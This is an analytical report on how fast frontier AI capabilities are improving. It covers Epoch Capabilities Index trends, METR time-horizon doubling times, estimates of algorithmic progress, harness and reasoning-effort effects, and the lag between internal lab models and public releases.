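The earlier analysis also required its two lines to meet, and chose the meeting point from 5,000 possible dates by finding the one that left the smallest errors. Joined lines cannot jump, so they have to cover the extra 5 points by turning upwards sooner and climbing more steeply. This probably explains why the break fell five months before the first reasoning model came out. The date given to one score may also have made the break earlier. The earlier analysis placed a Gemini 1.5 Pro score of 132 in May 2024, while the newer data give 127 for the May version and 133 for the September version.

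The two analyses are broadly consistent. The newer rates of 6 and 14 points a year fit the earlier analysis's 90% intervals, which were 6 to 11 before the break and 13 to 18 after it. In the earlier analysis, the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

Unlike the separate lines, the joined lines show that the best models without reasoning gained 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. Their average of 6 points a year combines one flat year with one fast year, so some of the speed-up occurred outside reasoning models. GPT-4's long lead also makes the later acceleration look larger than it would against a more typical period. METR found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly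 warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

### How fast the time horizon grows

METR expresses growth as a doubling time, the number of days it takes the best model's 50% time horizon to double. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/d).

METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its original tasks and the revised suite of January 2026. The yearly growth factor is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. A doubling time of 196.5 days therefore gives 2^1.86, or about 3.6.

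| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6 times | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6 times | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 10 times | 88.6 days | 17 times |

With either set of tasks, METR finds faster growth when it starts measuring from a later date, so the revision alone does not explain the acceleration, though it greatly affects its size. For the period since 2023, the doubling time is 35 days shorter with the revised tasks, which raises yearly growth from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

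The individual figures are also imprecise. The doubling time of 130.8 days has an interval of 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year. METR gave no interval for the 88.6 days, which must rest on very few models, since the revised suite covered only 14 and 11 of those set records. The long-run figure of 196.5 days mixes the two suites, because METR kept its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

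Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with one doubling, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 7 times. That almost exactly matches METR's figure since 2023, but partly by luck, because METR's figure includes the slower period before reasoning models and the 14 points cover only the faster period after. METR's figure since 2024, which is 17 times, is the fairer comparison. Both scales show that progress sped up, but they give different current rates.

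METR has added individual models but has not published a newer doubling time. The most striking addition is Claude Opus 4.6, which came 73 days after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293. Taken at face value, those two results imply that the horizon was doubling every 56 days. About a month earlier, a METR researcher had calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would take the best horizon from about five hours to a little under 20 by the end of 2026. The same researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts based on that trend already felt much too conservative.

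That step is too uncertain to rely on. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the model would have barely improved on Opus 4.5, while at 66 hours the horizon would have grown more than thirteenfold in ten weeks. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The ECI is a useful check because it doesn't depend on METR's small supply of very long tasks. On that index, Opus 4.6 looks like an ordinary release. It scored 155.0, about 2 points below the trend line for its release date and slightly less than GPT-5.2 Pro had scored two months before.

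### Whether progress really sped up

A bent line will fit past data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI accounted for this in its earlier analysis by using two standard criteria that penalise a model for each extra parameter. When it resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, the bent line still scored better in about 90% of the samples on the more lenient criterion and 80% on the stricter one. But Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens smoothly.

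Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a harder test, which measured how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, the researchers fitted every candidate curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, then measured its error in predicting the scores of models released in the following months. They added one more release to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. They had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

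They tried eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a straight line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five sped up smoothly. They ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

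They applied all eight to four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They built the third from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, using the same kind of logistic model that underlies the ECI. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

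More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers also tested four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, either by keeping the best score constant until a new model beat it or by drawing a straight line between records. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

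Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. In those fits, reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

The test gives much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does about what will happen next. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the three measures nearly as well as the separate lines did. The separate lines imply that next year's gain will be about the same as this year's, while an exponential implies a larger gain and a hyperbola a much larger one. Epoch therefore says that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. METR says that in its original paper, a constant doubling time fitted time horizons much better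 than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. But that paper's data ended in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning models, so there was little chance of detecting a change of pace.

Accurate predictions also can't rule out a distorted scale. As described in the last section, Lewis worried that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models more sharply and so exaggerate recent gains. If the early data used to fit a curve already contained this distortion, the curve would predict later scores better by continuing it.

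It is even harder to tell whether progress in public models accelerated again in 2026. The frontier rose at almost 17 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate falls to about 13 if the period is extended to mid-August, because no model beat Fable 5 in that time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that progress is accelerating. But he accepts that the public record alone is also consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

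### Work that is easy to check

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that a computer can usually check the answers in both fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that score well. This requires a reliable score. A program can run a piece of code or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't check whether the carpenter's tax appeal would persuade an official. Progress on tasks like this may therefore have sped up less, or not at all.

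Programs also grade the tasks in WeirdML V2, the measure on which progress did not accelerate, so it does not confirm this. Epoch suggests that progress there held steady because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. If that is right, some of the acceleration comes from models getting better at long stretches of work with tools, and someone who types a question into a chat window and takes the first answer may see less of it. The evidence is thin, however, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

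METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, described in the last section, partly tests whether the gains are confined to software and mathematics. Time horizons grew at similar rates in other domains, even robotics and self-driving, which suggests that the gains are broader.

The cross-domain results are good evidence that AI is improving in many fields, but much weaker evidence that the recent acceleration is also broad. Software horizons could have gone from growing slowly to growing quickly in 2024 while another field kept a steady pace throughout, and their average growth rates might still look similar. The nine benchmarks also all have clear scoring rules, so none of them is a good stand-in for the tax appeal.

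If the growth rates are alike, a field whose horizon is k times shorter is log₂(k) doublings behind. Kwa estimated that the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. That puts computer use about two years behind software if the doubling time is 131 days, or about three years behind if it is the long-run 196 days.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability, because METR reports very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons. For most recent models, the 80% horizon is four to seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, someone who needs an 80% success rate is therefore about 9 to 12 months behind the 50% figure. That is a substantial delay for a user who can't check the answers, and any delay in getting the model adds to it.

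The strongest challenge to equal growth rates comes from records of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening every month. If so, AI is improving more slowly at messy work than on benchmarks, rather than following the same path a few years behind, and the delays above are too short.

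The record covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam also had little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures in comparable detail. Still, the record is evidence about the kind of work that benchmarks leave out, and METR accepts part of the point. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

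### Turning points into months

A gap on the ECI means more to most people as a length of time. The conversion is

lag in years = gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

At 14 points a year, a one-point gain takes about 26 days, and a 7-point gap is a lag of six months. The example in the first section used a made-up rate of 10 points a year, so a six-month delay produced a gap of 5 points. The same delay produces a gap of 7 points at the measured rate, and would have produced a gap of 3 at the rate for models before reasoning.

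Converting a gap in points into a lag in months can be off by two months. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 with 161.7 points, someone still using Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1, was 8.6 points behind. Dividing by 14 points a year gives a lag of just over seven months, but Gemini 3 Pro had been the best public model on its release five months earlier. The estimate is too long because Gemini 3 Pro was a point below the trend line and GPT-5.5 Pro was well above it. Counting the months directly is better where the record shows when the frontier first reached a level. Division is useful when the record has no model at that level, or when only the gap is known.

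The scores are also uncertain. The 90% ranges for recent frontier models extend about 3 points in each direction, equivalent to 11 weeks of progress, so a calculated lag of a month or two could easily be zero.

A change in the rate causes a different sort of error. Suppose the frontier moved at r₁ points a year until T years ago, then jumped by j points and has moved at r₂ since. For a gap of g points that reaches back beyond the jump, the lag is

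L = T + (g − r₂T − j) ÷ r₁.

A model 26 points behind the frontier in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models, lags by about 2.2 years, or 26 months. The frontier gained 14 of those points in the last year and about 5 in the jump when reasoning models arrived. The remaining 7 points took about 1.2 years at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Dividing the whole gap by 14 points a year gives 22 months.

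By September 2026 this had become a minor problem, because reasoning models had been around for almost two years and their best score had risen by about 26 points. Any gap smaller than that falls entirely within the period of the faster rate. A recent speed-up would matter more. If the best score had been rising by 28 points a year for the past six months, a 14-point gap would be a lag of six months, but dividing by 14 points a year would give a lag of one year.

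The conversion also shows only how long ago the frontier was at a lagging model's current level, not how long that model's developer will need to reach today's frontier. A developer 10 points behind has a lag of about eight and a half months. If its models improve by only 10 points a year, it will need a full year to match today's best model, and by then the frontier will have advanced another 14 points.

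## Where do the gains come from, and which of them reach a user without effort?

The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) through several kinds of improvement. Laboratories train models with more computation, find better algorithms and data, and add a stage of reinforcement learning after the main training. These improvements change the model's weights, so everyone who uses the new model benefits. Laboratories also build better harnesses around models and let them use more computation on each answer. Those gains are outside the weights, so a user may have to pay for them, pick the right product or know how to set it up.

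### More training and better use of it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. With more compute, a company can train a larger model on more text, which improves its results on most tasks. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A user gets the improvement by switching to the new model. But a larger model costs more to run, so the company may reserve it for a more expensive plan.

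Better algorithms and data let a laboratory reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose a new training method needs only a third as much. A model trained this way on 10 units of compute performs like an old-style model trained on 30, and researchers call those 30 units its effective compute:

effective compute = A × C,

where C is the actual training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier, here 3.

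Gains in A can reduce the compute needed to train a model as well as improve its performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026) compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

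### The part that compute does not explain

Companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot observe A directly. They estimate it by measuring how fast capability grew, subtracting what the growth in compute accounts for, and crediting the rest to algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with METR's 50% time horizon, Y. Their equation is

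growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A),

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm, and ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Rearranging gives

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ ε) − growth of C.

Estimating ε required models that differed in compute but not in method. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that share a training recipe. Comparing the sizes gave an ε of about 0.454, which means ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

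A rough estimate of algorithmic progress starts from METR's original finding that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a log growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown by a factor of e^2.62, or about 14, each year. If actual training compute grew fourfold a year, its log growth rate was 1.39, which leaves 1.23 for algorithms, a factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues used compute estimates for the particular models in METR's data and got 1.265, a factor of about 3.5.

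The 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.667 to 3.614, which corresponds to 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Much of the uncertainty comes from ε. If its true value were 0.35, the rough calculation would give 7.5 instead of 3.4. The researchers urge caution because they measured ε on only two families of models.

The remainder also includes every improvement that the equation leaves out. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. With that figure and the same assumptions, the formula gives an algorithmic gain of about 18-fold a year. Some of this gain must come from reasoning models' longer answers, which require computation at the time of use and have no term in the equation.

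Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation on the scale that became the ECI and found that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, equivalent to 13 points on today's index. About 7 of those points would have come from better algorithms and data even if training compute had stayed fixed, which leaves about 6 for the growth in compute. This is the most useful breakdown available, but the split is very uncertain, with a range equivalent to 2 to 12 points for the gain at fixed compute.

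The two shares are also not independent, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the main constraint on algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon. When they also account for the work of human researchers, the growth rate of the time horizon still falls by about 45%.

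### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds the data and model size fixed, so it counts only improvements in the training method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a capability is probably easier than reaching it first, because later developers can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho's best guess covers all stages of training.

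| Estimate | What it counts | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Training method only | 1.6 times | not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in time horizon beyond compute | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Growth in the index beyond compute | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
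| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 60 times | not given |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and is confident only that the gain is probably several-fold a year. He also doubts that it comes from a steady supply of new algorithms. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are not very different.

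One possible explanation is that a few old inventions save more compute as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over roughly a decade at the largest scales. Measured in logarithms, 72% of it came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in very small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory that trains ever larger Transformers therefore appears to be making algorithmic progress even if it invents nothing. But the researchers extrapolated from their experiments to models at least 100,000 times larger, so the size of this effect at the frontier is uncertain.

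The other explanation is better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the gain. Laboratories have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to examples written by other models, often aimed at particular skills. Ho thinks this shift explains better than scale why capabilities kept improving over the past year, when training compute grew little. Like better algorithms, better data improves the weights, so users benefit without doing anything. But the improvement may be uneven. The self-employed carpenter with the disputed tax bill probably benefits more from new training examples about tax disputes than from new data about programming.

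### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) measures the value of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models by estimating how much more pretraining compute (compute for the main training on text) an older model would have needed to match a reasoning model. GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across three tests of science and mathematics, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

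At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points, almost twice the 5-point jump when reasoning models arrived. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference, because reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 helped little with personal writing and editing. The carpenter should therefore gain more from reasoning when the model checks the sums in the tax office's letter than when it polishes the reply.

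Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the tenfold gain, roughly threefold each, since the two multiply. Epoch estimated this by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The estimate assumes that the newer model is just the older one with reasoning training added, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It also probably overstates training's share, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

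Extended thinking then multiplied the output by another 10 to 20 times, which raises the cost of every answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists Astra at $40 per million output tokens for developers, so 20,000 tokens of thinking cost 80 cents. Subscribers wait longer and use up more of their allowance. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who called Astra the smartest model they had worked with, but who ran through the $20 quota too quickly and kept another model for everyday coding.

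ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how much extra thinking can help when the model and harness stay fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort, 38.6% with medium and 62.7% with the maximum. More thinking did not always help, since the model scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than with low effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less than the medium-effort one, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, perhaps because a model wastes fewer moves once it has worked out a game.

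With a different harness, the effort setting hardly mattered. The same model scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off and between 98% and 99.9% at every other setting.

### What a harness can add

That second harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, mainly improves the model's memory. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this hurt GPT-5.6 Sol because the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record of play grew. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, a technique called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many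 tokens.

ARC Prize has since tested newer models both ways. Its November results, which Mowshowitz quotes, include the first perfect score.

| Model | Standard set-up | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% for $26,100 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | 54.9% for $5,500 | 98.2% for $1,500 |
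| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% for $24,200 | 100% for $4,100 |

Upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added fewer than 8 points on the standard set-up, while changing the harness around GPT-6.2 Astra added almost 30. A harness can therefore matter more than a new model, but some new models bring larger gains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official test in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% two months later, a gain of 55 points.

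Readers can easily credit the model with gains that came from its harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, without naming the harness beside either score. About 37 of the 92 points between them came from the change of harness.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize kept its set-up minimal to compare models fairly, without company-specific settings. That is a good reason, but it makes the standard score a poor guide to what a customer gets. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so those users had the better memory without doing anything. Developers who built products on OpenAI's older interface had to know about the settings and switch them on.

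Long puzzle games depend unusually heavily on memory, and the effect is smaller in most other tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the same model scored 52.1% on a test of command-line work with one harness and 57.8% with another. The lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as many input tokens, so a user could pay far more for a worse result.

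Upgrading the model usually helps more than changing the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares models run in the same simple harness on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8%. The survey also found that the best freely available harnesses came within 2 to 4 points of the scores that companies reported for their own models, so a programmer who chooses a good free harness loses little, at least on this kind of task.

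*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports mixed results from a test outside programming, in which four models worked on cases about banking conduct rules using five harnesses. Averaged over the models, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92% depending on the harness. One small Qwen model scored 93.6% when a second step reviewed its answers, but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. For another model, the choice of harness had no detectable effect. Each pairing of model and harness was tested on only 156 cases, so the evidence that some models depend more on their harness than others is suggestive at best.

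Some of the largest harness effects may partly reflect poor connections between the harness and the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also cites Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of these comparisons come from single runs, so nobody has established whether changing the harness typically moves a score more than running the same harness again. A gap of 3 or 4 points might be chance, but a gap as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3 is very unlikely to be, since it appeared with all four models in the table and at every effort setting for GPT-6 Astra.

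### What the user has to do

Harnesses also seem to matter less as models improve, because a strong model can solve many of the problems without the extra help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared elaborate coding harnesses with a minimal one and found that the advantage of the elaborate ones generally shrank with stronger models. The advantage was about 10 to 14 points for weaker models, while the harness SWE-agent added only 4 points to Claude 4 Sonnet. The decline was uneven because some models were too weak to use a complex harness properly.

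In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much a model improves through techniques that don't require expensive retraining, such as giving it tools or prompting it to reason in steps. According to Epoch AI's summary, each technique usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At that time, someone had to apply these techniques from outside the model. Laboratories have since trained models to reason and use tools, and have built both abilities into their products. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much a user could improve a current model by hand.

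Non-specialists have to do the least to benefit from a gain in the model's weights. When the company replaces the model offered on the carpenter's plan, the same question gets a better answer, even if the carpenter doesn't notice the change. In the first section's terms, this kind of gain raises F, the capability of the frontier, and reaches each group of users after its usual lag.

Whether a user gets longer thinking depends on price and on the setting that the user or the product selects. If longer thinking accounts for half of the tenfold gain from early reasoning models, a person who always gets the quick answer loses about 4 or 5 ECI points on problems that suit reasoning. At 14 points a year, that is roughly four months of progress. This estimate is based on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. With a better harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's effort setting made almost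 no difference.

How much a user gains from a harness depends mostly on whoever designed the product. In a well-made app, the carpenter can upload the letter and three years of receipts, and the software will keep track of them over a long conversation. A tax-advice website could use the same model with a harness that drops the oldest documents as the conversation grows. The carpenter would get worse help there and couldn't easily tell whether the model or the website was at fault. To fix it, they would have to switch products or build a better set-up themselves, which takes skill that a non-specialist lacks.

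## How far ahead of public models are the ones laboratories use themselves?

Even a well-designed product can't give the carpenter an unreleased model. During 2026, Anthropic's staff typically had a new model for six weeks to four months before the company released it or one as good. The staff's models scored a few points higher on general tests than the public ones. An outside review estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Laboratories can also run any model, released or not, with far more computation than most customers would pay for.

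### From the end of training to public release

Measuring this lag requires knowing when a laboratory first had a model and when the public got that model or an equal one. Companies announce release dates, but the date a laboratory first had a model usually emerges only from a leak, a risk report or an outside review. Anthropic's 2026 models have the best-documented dates.

| Internal model | When the laboratory had it | First public equal | Lag | How firm the figure is |
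|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Training over by 27 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 74 days or more | Lower bound |
| Model 2 | In use by 15 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 117 to 131 days | Counts only Anthropic's releases |
| Model 3 | Training ended in August or September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 40 to 100 days | Range, because the exact day is unknown |
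| Model 4 | Training ended in September or October 2026 | None by early December | 35 days or more | Lower bound, still growing |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In existence by August 2026 | The same model, September 2026 | A few weeks or more | Lower bound |

The date for Mythos comes from a leak, in which a faulty setting exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the files included a draft announcement saying the company had finished training the model. Training must have ended before the leak, so 74 days is a minimum. Kwa links a jump in how much code Anthropic's staff produced in the first quarter of 2026 to Mythos Preview, which suggests that the staff were using it well before the end of March.

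Another company's model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. In May, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the trend line of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The line for reasoning models would give it a score of about 159.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, 27 days after the leak, scored 161.7. People who wanted general ability may therefore have waited about a month, although the scores are uncertain enough that either model could be several points ahead.

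Models 2, 3 and 4 are codenames METR used for unreleased Anthropic models, and The Indian Express gives the months in which their training ended. Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, describes Model 2 as already in heavy use. The public first learned of Model 2 when the report came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic never released Model 2. The table pairs it with Fable 5.2 because Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says all three internal models were better than any the public had seen when METR reported in early November. However, GPT-6 Astra might have matched Model 2 in September, which would cut the lag to about two months.

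Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

OpenAI's dates are less precise. In August, Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra because it could not rule out that the model was too capable at hacking. ARC Prize had results for Astra in September. Earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that strong for many months.

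### How large the gap in capability is

A long wait doesn't always mean a large gap. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and so can't be compared directly with the public one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had been publicly available since June. So in July, Anthropic's staff had a model that scored only about 1.5 points higher than the one its customers could use. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on this index, so 1.5 points was about five weeks of progress at that rate.

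Anthropic described Model 2 as slightly stronger overall but weaker in some areas. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, a test built from the company's real research tasks. Mythos Preview scored 8 points lower, and Anthropic's human researchers score 85%.

The gap was wider in the autumn. Mowshowitz puts Mythos 5.2 a little under 5 points ahead of Mythos 5.1. Shortly before its release, anyone limited to version 5.1 was almost four months behind at the old rate of progress, or about two months behind at the new one. Mowshowitz judges Models 3 and 4 to be reasonably close in capability, so Fable 5.2 then closed most of the gap in a day. The laboratory's lead grows while it keeps a new model to itself, faster if its progress is faster, and shrinks when it releases one.

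### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

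They held about 15 interviews with key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic also showed them its training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently its training methods used compute, among other things. It withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

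METR's main measurement compares how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This wider range seems right, because the 95% interval applies to one way of doing the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

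When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The reliability of the 1.9 estimate depends partly on which explanation is correct, and METR does not claim to know.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up, because compute has not been growing faster than before. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without that help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

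### Why the unreleased models matter

A single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, fits the scores of Anthropic's public models nearly as well as a steeper trend does. There are too few scores after the jump to tell which is right. Anthropic's own calculations in April showed that the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to bend. The growth rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the company placed the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it placed the bend one model later.

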